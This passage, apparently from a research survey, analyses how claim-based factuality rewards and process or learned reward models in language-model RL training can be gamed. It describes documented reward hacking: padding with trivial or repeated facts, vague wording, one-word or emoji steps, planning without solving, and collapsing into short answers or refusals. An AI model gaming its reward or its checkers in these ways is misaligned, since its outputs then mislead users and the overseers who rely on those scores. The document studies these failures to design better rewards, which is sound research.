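Here $q_t$ is the size of the change at token $t$, $\bar q$ is its average over the response, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the response has a weight of −1, a token with three times the average change gets a weight of −2, and a token with no change gets −0.5. The multipliers average 1, so the response's total credit does not change.

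This comes close to the second kind of safe change described above. The method compares two sets of next-token predictions, which depend on the text so far and not on the token the model then writes. The multiplier is also always positive. With a single reward, it mostly changes how fast the model learns at each point, not which tokens it favours there. The match isn't exact, because $\bar q$ depends on the whole response, and some of the verifier's information, such as a database error, also comes from it.

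With several rewards, the multipliers also change the trade-off between them. Suppose a token gets +1 from the answer reward and −1 from the factual reward. With equal weights, these cancel. If the token's multipliers are 0.5 for the answer reward and 2 for the factual reward, the total is −1.5.

MRTPO also normalises each reward separately before adding them together, as the earlier method GDPO does. This prevents different combinations of rewards with the same sum from getting the same weight, but it can exaggerate small differences in a claim score. The table compares the two approaches on four responses, leaving out a later rescaling that affects all four equally.

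| Answer reward | Claim score | Weight if added first | Weight if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.02 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 0 | 0.52 | −0.98 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Normalising separately gives the correct first response the same weight as the incorrect last one. A difference of 0.02 in the claim score counts as much as whether the answer is correct. To use this approach with claim checks, one would have to set a minimum spread or reduce the weight of the claim score.

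The experiments cover database queries, instruction following and calls to software tools, but not factual claims. On database queries with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, accuracy averaged over three training runs was 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. Shuffling MRTPO's multipliers among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depended on their positions. Using one set of multipliers for all the rewards together gave 72.6%. In tool use, the two methods' final results were close, but after ten training steps the model followed the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and 2% with GDPO. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

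The method locates relevant tokens only roughly. When the model followed an instruction about a known part of the response, such as its closing phrase, about 30% of the measured change fell on the part the verifier checks, which made up about a tenth of the response. That is about three times what an even spread would give, but most of the change still fell elsewhere. A claim checker that can quote the incorrect words in a response already locates the error more precisely, so MRTPO seems more useful when no such quote is available.

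### Why FSPO's results disagree

Outside groups have tested FSPO more than any other method here, and the results conflict. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every row. Li and Ng compare FSPO with GRPO only in graphs of accuracy during training, and only for a different version of the model.

| Trained by | Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ng | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | 36.7 | – | 54.0 |
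| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | 30.4 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Responses without errors, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Gui and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct answers, three datasets | 62.3 | 80.7 | 73.0 |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct answers, three datasets | 67.8 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Correct answers, five datasets | 30.3 | 32.6 | 33.5 |

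FSPO improved on the untrained model in five of the six rows, but it beat GRPO only in the last row, by about a point. In Gui and colleagues' runs with Llama, FSPO gave fewer correct answers than GRPO but also fewer hallucinated ones, 11.8% against 16.1%. With Qwen, it gave fewer correct answers and more hallucinated ones.

The other groups were also testing FSPO as a rival to their own methods, and they may not have tuned it equally well. In Xie and colleagues' runs with Qwen, FSPO scored 36.2% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 53.2%. FSPO is meant to leave training on mathematics unchanged, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. With Llama, the two were within a point of each other on MATH-500, but FSPO trailed GRPO on three of the four hallucination benchmarks. Fan and colleagues tried both the original settings and alternatives and kept the better result. In their tests, FSPO had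 the highest average of the four earlier methods on all four models.

Only two of these comparisons isolate the change of sign, because they give FSPO and GRPO the same response reward. Li and Ng added their sentence scores to GRPO's reward and still found that FSPO did better on MATH-500 and on HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses between a true and a false answer. Li and colleagues used the share of true claims as the reward for both methods. In their tests on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B wrote responses with more claims and more errors when trained with FSPO than with GRPO. This fits the derivation that FSPO reinforces supported statements regardless of the response's reward. Li and Ng's two tests would be unlikely to reveal this effect, since both score only the final answer, so additional claims in the reasoning don't affect the score.

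## What each way of counting claims rewards

Even perfectly placed token rewards train the model toward the highest-scoring responses, which may be padded, vague or nearly empty. For each common way of counting claims, a short calculation shows which response scores best, and published training runs show how far models move toward it.

### The best response under each total

Suppose a model can choose among many claims, each with probability $p$ of being true. The checker makes no mistakes and counts every claim once. A response has $T$ true claims, $F$ false claims and $N=T+F$ in total.

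If the reward only penalises false claims, the total is $-F$, where $F$ is the number of false claims. Adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ changes the total by $-(1-p)$ on average. This is never positive, so making no claims maximises the expected reward. A claim that is certain to be true leaves the total unchanged.

If the reward is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, $T-F$, adding a claim with probability $p$ of being true changes the reward by $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average. The response with the highest expected reward therefore includes every claim the model has more than a 50% chance of getting right, up to the maximum length. Easy facts are the surest way to earn a point, since "She was a scientist" earns as much as the date of a little-known prize.

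The share of true claims, $T/N$, works the other way. Another claim raises it on average only if

$$\frac{T+p}{N+1}>\frac{T}{N},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{T}{N}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected share of claims that pass the check only if the new claim is more likely to pass than the average of those already made. The best response is therefore the single claim most likely to pass, or several that are equally likely. The share is undefined for a response with no claims, so the designer has to assign it a value. A value of 1 gives that response the same score as a perfect answer, and a value of 0 gives it the lowest possible score.

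Subtracting $c$ for every claim gives the total $T-cN$. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true changes the total by $p-c$ on average, so a claim is worth making when confidence in it exceeds $c$. At $c=0.5$ the total is half of true minus false, and at $c=1$ it is the pure penalty $-F$. A designer who thinks that one false claim cancels out $w$ true ones should set $c=w/(1+w)$, which is 0.6 for $w=1.5$ and 0.9 for $w=9$.

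| Total | Another claim helps if $p$ exceeds | A (5 true) | B (12 true, 4 false) | C (no claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-F$ | 1 (never) | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| $T-F$ | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| $T/N$ | the current share | 1.00 | 0.75 | undefined |
| $T/(N+1)$ | the current score | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0 |
| $T-0.5N$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| $T-0.6N$ | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| $T-0.7N$ | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

B makes eleven more claims than A and seven more true ones. B therefore scores higher when the penalty per claim is below 7/11, or about 0.64, and A scores higher when it is above that.

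The fourth row is Chen and colleagues' version of the share, which adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This changes which response scores best. If every claim is true, the score is $N/(N+1)$, which keeps rising as $N$ grows, so a model with an endless supply of claims that are certain to be true does best by listing them all. The gains shrink quickly, from 0.033 for the fifth true claim to 0.002 for the twenty-first.

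### Penalties and silence

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward of 1 if an answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, so adding a true claim did not increase the reward. In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge. Even with this penalty, the model's claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, while the proportion of answers without an unsupported sentence rose from 20.6% to 51.2%. With Qwen3-4B, claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 and the proportion rose from 21.4% to 41.2%.

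A year earlier, the same group had reported this problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They call brief, uninformative answers a common form of reward hacking in their experiments, and they tried rewarding detail. One version added a reward for making as many claims as the original model. It lengthened the answers late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared, as one would expect when the reward also counts false claims. Another version rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the trained model's shorter ones.

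A reward that favours refusing can still produce a model that rarely refuses. KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. Ignoring its other terms, answering has the higher expected reward only if $2p-(1-p)>1$, or $p>2/3$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the method, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training collapsed into refusals. A run that kept the initial training but used a different learning rate refused only 0.2% of the time near its end.

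### Training for precision can lengthen answers

The first improvements a model finds can also lead it away from the response that scores best. When the score is the share of true claims, response B can reach 0.80 either by dropping one false claim (12/15) or by adding four easy facts (16/20). If the model finds easy facts more readily than its own mistakes, training will lengthen its answers, even though the best response is a single safe claim.

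Chen and colleagues found something like this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards based on VeriScore and tested it on six sets of factual prompts. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, and the numbers in brackets are the weights of the added terms.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
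|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (0.01), relevance (0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| Precision, detail (0.1), relevance (0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In this table, rewarding precision alone did not lead to the short answers that Chen and colleagues warn about. The model made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, perhaps helped by the added 1 in the formula. Despite these better counts, the judge preferred the original model's answers, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's facts being less relevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The answer described him as an immigration attorney,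 stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The detail term, $\log(1+T)$, seems to make this worse, but at a weight of 0.01 it is too small to explain much. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through this term, while the higher precision adds about 0.05. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the change. The term matters more at a weight of 0.1, where there are 44.2 supported claims but also more unsupported ones, and the win rate is below 50%.

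The relevance term adds 0.1 to the reward when an answer wins the comparison with the reference answer. Doubling an error-free answer from 20 claims to 40 raises $T/(N+1)$ by only 0.023, so if the padding makes the answer lose that comparison, the answer loses more than four times as much reward as the padding added.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by its own version of this model. But that version was trained for only a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues' model, and its reward barely changed, so the figure can't show that training caused the irrelevant claims.

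### Dilution and caution in Baichuan-M3

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes two failures in training a medical language model. The usual reward is a task score minus a penalty equal to the share of claims that fail the check. A model can reduce this penalty by adding correct claims instead of fixing wrong ones. One wrong dose among five claims gives a penalty of 0.2, but adding fifteen harmless facts lowers it to 0.05 and leaves the dose wrong. A model can also become so cautious that it shortens its answers and stops trying more complex reasoning.

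To counter dilution, the team groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once. It then weights each remaining claim by its greatest similarity to any sentence in the response. The weights are meant to penalize errors in the main diagnosis more than errors in side remarks, but similarity to the response is a poor measure of importance. A trivial fact with its own sentence matches that sentence closely and gets nearly full weight, while a crucial dose inside a long sentence may match less well. Grouping should stop a model from repeating one safe fact in different words, but fifteen different safe facts would still dilute an error.

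Against excessive caution, the team multiplies the factual penalty by a gate that depends on the task score:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_{\text{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)/0.2}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria. $R_{\text{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of failing claims. The gate removes nearly all of the factual penalty when $R_{\text{task}}$ is below 0.75 and applies nearly all of it above 0.95, so weak answers can improve before the penalty has much effect.

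The gate can also make a better answer earn less than a worse one with the same error rate. Suppose 20% of the weighted claims fail. As the task score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the gate rises from 0.08 to 0.92 and the total reward falls from 0.785 to 0.715. This happens only if more than 8% of the weighted claims fail, but that threshold is close to the average failure rate for the model without factual training.

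The published results show no serious harm from this. With factual training, the proportion of claims that the checker refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the proportion it found uncertain fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. But both rates are shares of all claims, so padding would lower them too, and the team doesn't report claim counts with them.

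### The cost per claim in CURE

The reward in Liu and Wang's method, CURE, is the cost-per-claim total with $c=0.6$. They introduced $c$ because a model that earns a point for each true claim and loses nothing for a false one does best by making as many claims as it can. They tried values of $c$ from 0 to 1 and plotted accuracy against recall, the proportion of a reference list of facts that the answers covered. Setting $c=0.6$ gave the best combinations, and setting $c=1$ made the model conservative and reduced recall. Both findings fit the calculation, as does BALTO's ablation, in which answers were mostly more informative at lower confidence thresholds.

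Most of CURE's gain in accuracy on biographies came from better confidence values rather than the factual reward. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% when Liu and Wang trained the model to give better confidence values, and then to 65.9% when they added the factual reward. The final answers leave out claims with a confidence below 0.8, so better confidence values raise accuracy by themselves.

CURE gives an answer that breaks its rules a fixed score of −1, which can be higher than the score of an answer that follows them. For example, an answer with two true and six false claims scores 2 − 4.8 = −2.8. If most of the sampled answers to a hard question are that bad, an answer that breaks the rules scores above the group's average, so GRPO gives it a positive weight. The best answer still follows the rules, since a single false claim scores only −0.6, but training may take longer to find it.

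### Repeated, trivial and split claims

So far we have assumed that each claim counts once and that all true claims are equally useful, but real checkers don't guarantee either. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, notes that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower a score because the checker evaluates the same claim several times. If the reward subtracts $c$ for each claim, every repetition of a true claim earns another $1-c$.

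Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, measured how much a model could gain this way. They wrote a few sample biographies that stated only obvious facts and others that repeated easy facts in different words. They had a model produce more of each kind and fine-tuned two models on the results. Ordinary biographies from Mistral-7B-Instruct had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the trivial ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with trivial facts. The experiment shows that the score is easy to inflate, but because the models learned by imitating examples, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find the same tricks. Chen and colleagues' trained model stated less relevant facts, which is better evidence that it would.

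Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Core, that selects claims before checking them. It gives more weight to claims that are harder to guess from generic statements such as "this person exists". It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

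Splitting is harder to define as cheating, because one sentence can reasonably count as one claim or several. Suppose a sentence gives a birthplace and a birth year, and only the birthplace is right. Counted as one claim, the sentence is false and earns $-c$. Counted as two, it earns $1-2c$, which is higher whenever $c$ is below 1. If both facts are right, splitting doubles the reward. The share of true claims changes less when splitting affects true and false text alike. Jiang and colleagues' ordinary biographies scored 53.9% instead of 54.0% with a method that splits sentences more finely.

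In CURE, the model that receives the reward also writes the list of claims, and the checker uses that list unchanged. CURE's rules require the claims to be relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning, but they don't limit how finely the model divides its facts. A separate program that extracts and merges claims would give the model less control over the count, though the model could still influence it by writing short, simple sentences.

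### Vague wording

If one statement implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. "He died in 1921" implies "he died in the 1920s", so the vaguer version is safer. Every total in the table gives the two statements the same credit when they are true, so none favours the more precise version.

Liu and Wang's instructions illustrate the size of the effect with an 1886 strike in Chicago at which police killed some of the demonstrators. The claim that two people died is given a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that several died is given 0.95. If 0.6 is subtracted for each claim, the precise claim has an expected reward of −0.2 and the vague one has 0.35.

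Readers would probably prefer the vague wording here, because sources disagree on the number. But the reward also favours vagueness when the model is very likely to get the exact answer right. If it would be right about the year 97% of the time and about the decade 99% of the time, the decade still earns slightly more. Giving precise claims more credit would fix this, but too much credit would reward guessing again. If a correct year earned three times as much as a correct decade, and 0.6 were deducted for either claim, the year would be the better choice whenever it had more than about a 33% chance of being right.

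### Omissions

A checker evaluates only the claims it receives, so it can't penalise an answer for leaving out the main point. Penalising omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain.

Li and colleagues at Baidu, a separate group from the one that developed BALTO, build such lists in their method KLCF. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. During training, one part of the reward measures how much of this checklist the answer covers and how often it contradicts the items it addresses. Another part, the truthfulness reward, is the average score that a small checking model gives the answer's claims.

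They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different mixtures of the two parts. The recall figures below are the number of supported claims, capped at 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, divided by that cap. These figures measure how many supported claims an answer makes, not whether it covers what the question asked for.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
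|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6 |

The truthfulness reward is a version of the share of claims that are true. As expected, it cut the number of supported claims almost in half on LongWiki. On LongFact the number rose slightly, but a judge preferred the original model's answers about two-thirds of the time, so a claim count would not have shown the decline in quality. Adding the checklist raised the win rate to 94.6% and kept precision above its starting level on both tests.

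Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach, with lists of required and optional points that two stronger models wrote. Rewarding only coverage of the list raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 0.459 to 0.546 and its claims per answer from 16.0 to 36.0, but the proportion of fully supported answers fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. A reward that combined coverage, support and a judge's preference raised coverage less, to 0.499, but increased the proportion of fully supported answers to 27.3%.

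Where the checklist comes from probably matters. KLCF's checklist contains only facts that the original model has already stated, so the model can usually cover them without guessing. A checklist from a stronger model may include facts that the trained model doesn't know, which rewards guessing if the checking is weak. But KLCF's checklist can't show that an answer leaves out something the original model never mentioned.

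### When saying less is the aim

Some of these changes are improvements. A model that knows little about a minor politician should write little, and RLFH's lower response rate may partly reflect this. Before the training that Wang and colleagues described in 2025, Qwen3-4B answered 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 70.6% incorrectly. After training, one version answered 0.7% correctly and 5.0% incorrectly. It lost most of its correct answers, but hardly anyone would accept that many more errors to get them back.

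The comparison of responses A and B suggests a way to tell useful caution from harmful caution. Work out what proportion of the claims lost in training were true, and compare it with the cost per claim that suits the application. If the lost claims were true less often than that, the model was right to drop them. Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives these figures for the same trained model on three tests:

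| Test | Claims per answer | True claims per answer | Proportion of lost claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 18% |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a document) | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 73% |
| LongFact (open factual questions) | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 84% |

On biographies, the model mostly stopped making things up. On LongFact, it lost more than five true claims for every false one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than five times as much harm as a true one does good. These are net figures, since the trained model also makes some new claims. This comparison assumes that all true claims are equally valuable, so if the claims lost on LongFact were mostly filler, the shorter answers could still be better.

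Detecting padding requires a different test, because Chen and colleagues' precision-only model would easily pass this one. The model made more true claims and fewer false ones, and only comparing whole answers revealed a problem. Checking answers against a list of required points can also reveal such a problem, and it shows which points an answer leaves out.

To check whether vague wording is justified, one can ask the original model directly for the missing detail several times. If it gives the right year almost every time but the trained model writes "early in the century", training has made the answer vaguer than it needs to be. If the repeated answers disagree, the vaguer wording is justified.

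A designer can also leave part of the decision to the user. With CURE's confidence values, each user can set a threshold and ignore the claims below it. How well this filtering works depends on how well the values separate true claims from false ones. On FactBench, a set of difficult factual prompts, a randomly chosen true claim got a higher value than a randomly chosen false one about two times out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

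## Reward hacking recorded with learned reward models and step-by-step rewards

Claim-based rewards are new, and most published training runs with them are short. Researchers have trained models much further on other imperfect rewards, including those from models that learned to predict which of two responses people prefer and from process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Models trained on these rewards have padded their responses, repeated themselves and stopped answering. Whether claim checks would lead to the same behaviour depends on what caused it.

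### Reward models for whole responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its score serves as the response-level reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising such a score too far. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

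The curve has a simple form. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score is then roughly

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty here). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. A policy that has moved 2.7 times as far as the best one, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence, has therefore lost everything it gained.

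In a post summarising the paper, the team reports that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at each KL distance. In their set-up, the penalty worked like stopping training early.

The same pattern has since appeared in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape matters less than the rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before a model finishes its first pass through the training data. The effect of more preference data is less clear, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no explicit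 law for it.

A claim checker is also a proxy, so a similar rise and fall is plausible, though nobody has fitted the curve to claim rewards. The proxy can fail because the checker's verdict is wrong or because a count of true claims doesn't measure what the reader needed. The second problem appeared when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on precision alone. Its claims were more accurate, but a judge preferred the original model's answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case of a reward that leaves out most of the goal. The reward for chart questions covered only the answer's format, and it rose 4.7-fold in training while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

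### Length as a shortcut

The best-known exploit in RLHF is making responses longer. *ODIN* (2024) traces it to the reward model, which is trained on human choices that lean towards longer responses. In the test pairs, people preferred the longer response 66% of the time. A standard reward model matched their choice in 86.8% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 39.3% of those where they preferred the shorter one. It therefore scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs, which exaggerated the human preference for length.

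The paper's remedy gives the reward model two outputs that share internal features. Training makes their sum predict people's choices, while pushing one output to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning uses only the second output. This output agreed with people about as often as the standard model did (69.2% against 70.1%), and its scores had almost no correlation with length across the test responses. When comparing two responses, however, it still picked the longer one about 73% of the time, so some of the length bias apparently remained.

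In GPT-4's comparisons, policies trained on this output scored higher than other policies with responses of similar length. The standard remedies helped less. A stronger KL penalty limited response length but moved the policy back towards its starting point and lowered its scores. Capping the reward worked only with careful tuning, and a fixed penalty per token can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length.

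With claim checks, longer answers usually score higher because the sum of positive verdicts grows with each true claim. The checker itself judges claims one at a time and has no obvious bias toward length. Part of that growth is intended, since a longer answer may contain more useful facts. Training the score to be uncorrelated with length, as in ODIN, would therefore remove some of what a claim count is supposed to measure. A penalty for each claim addresses the problem more directly.

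### Repetition under step rewards

Process reward models are closer to claim checks because they score parts of a response. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model gave each step a score between 0 and 1. To train the process reward model, they had another language model continue from each step eight times and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

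The policy learned to write more and more short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it started with sensible steps that scored above 0.9 and ended with steps of one word, such as "ready", or an emoji. These still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the response received a total reward of 146. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps add up to more reward than a correct answer.

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely answer (%) | Accuracy, sampled answers (%) |
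|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus step scores (after one pass over the data) | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Plus step scores with Clip, then Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Standardising the step scores only delayed the problem, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes over the data to 12.4% after five. Gao, Xu and colleagues also added useless steps to a correct solution by hand and compared the total rewards. With enough repeated steps, the padded solution could outscore the original, even when they averaged the scores over the steps or subtracted a penalty for each step.

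A claim checker would give no reward for the word "ready", which contains no claim. But it may well give +1 for a repeated true sentence, far more than 0.13, so a model could use the same exploit with repeated or obvious facts instead of emojis.

### What Clip and Delta do to the total

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two remedies, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and then sets anything positive to zero:

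$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Here $p_k$ is the score of step $k$. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0, and one that scores 0.20 earns −0.30. An extra step can no longer raise the total. Applied to claims, Clip would in effect penalise only false ones, which favours making no claims. In mathematics, the reward for a correct answer counters this, because a model that writes nothing misses the 5 points.

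Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its whole score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. For a solution with $K$ steps, the added rewards come to

$$(p_1-p_2)+(p_2-p_3)+\dots+(p_{K-2}-p_{K-1})+p_{K-1}=p_1$$

All the scores except the first cancel, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes. A return of 146 is therefore impossible.

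Delta doesn't meet the end condition because the first step's score, $p_1$, is still in the objective. The damage is limited because $p_1$ is at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so a correct answer always outranks a wrong one. But with the team's KL penalty of 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in $p_1$ between two otherwise equal responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by $e$, about 2.7. If Delta were applied to claims, the total would still include the verdict on the first claim, and the model could learn to open with a safe one.

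Delta also has a problem of timing.

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 (last) | – | 0 | 0 |

The reward-to-go of each step is that step's own score. Gao, Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since later steps can't inflate the credit of earlier ones. But each step's reward depends on the step after it, which breaks the rule that later text must not change earlier rewards. Suppose the model has finished step 4 and is ready to answer. If it answers, the added reward-to-go is 0. If it first inserts a useless step that scores 0.9, the added reward-to-go is 0.9. The total is still $p_1$, because the reward on step 4 drops by 0.9, but the useless step's reward-to-go doesn't include that loss. The update therefore favours the extra step even though it doesn't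 raise the total.

This effect follows from the formula, but it may be weak in practice, because training with Delta was stable in the experiments. Applying Clip before Delta removes it, because all scores are then zero or negative and an extra step before the answer can't have a higher reward-to-go than the answer. That may be why the combination gave the best accuracy for the most likely answer, but it led by only about a point, and Clip alone did slightly better on sampled answers. A designer could also reverse the differences and give each step its own score minus the previous one, as in the running-share scheme, with a final deduction if the rewards have to sum to zero.

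### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute reward hacking to summing the step rewards. They trained a process reward model on human labels of individual steps and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One of their examples has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, several of which are wrong. The scores below are the differences between their reported returns.

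| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Minimum-based return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The whole response earns a reward of 2.54, but its three planning steps alone would earn 2.71. The model can therefore raise its reward by planning without solving anything, and it learned to do so. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training collapsed just as early when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the correct answer.

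Rewarding individual claims can produce the same failure even when the checker makes no errors. Background facts are easy to get right, but the claim that answers the question may be harder. Suppose the score is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones. If three background facts earn +3 and the answer has a 40% chance of being true, adding the answer lowers the expected score by 0.2. The highest-scoring response on average is therefore the three background facts with no answer.

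### The minimum instead of the sum

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. A response is worth only as much as its worst step, so the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big(\min(p_1,\dots,p_n)\big)$$

In the example, step 7 has the lowest score. Every step up to and including it gets a return of −0.70, and the steps after it get 0. To produce these returns with ordinary reinforcement learning code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that grows quickly as the score falls:

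$$p_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-p_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/\tau}}\;p_i$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its score. Cheng and colleagues use 0.1.

Adding a step can't raise the minimum score, so repetition and extra planning don't increase the reward, but leaving out a step can't lower it either. If claims are scored +1 or −1, the minimum is +1 when every claim is true and −1 when any is false. Response A gets +1, response B gets −1, and a response with only one trivial claim ties with A. Wang and colleagues' models made fewer claims per answer under essentially the same all-or-nothing reward.

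The method also has a timing problem when all the scores are positive. Suppose the first step of a two-step response scores 0.9 and the second could score either 0.95 or 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the totals are 0.92 and 0.51, so the better response gets the higher total. But the second step's own return is 0.36 if it scores 0.95 and 0.49 if it scores 0.5, so the update for that step favours the worse choice. As with Delta, the rest of the change in the total is assigned to the first step, which the model has already written. Rewarding each step by the change it makes to the running minimum would fix this, because the second step would get 0 if it scored 0.95 and −0.4 if it scored 0.5.

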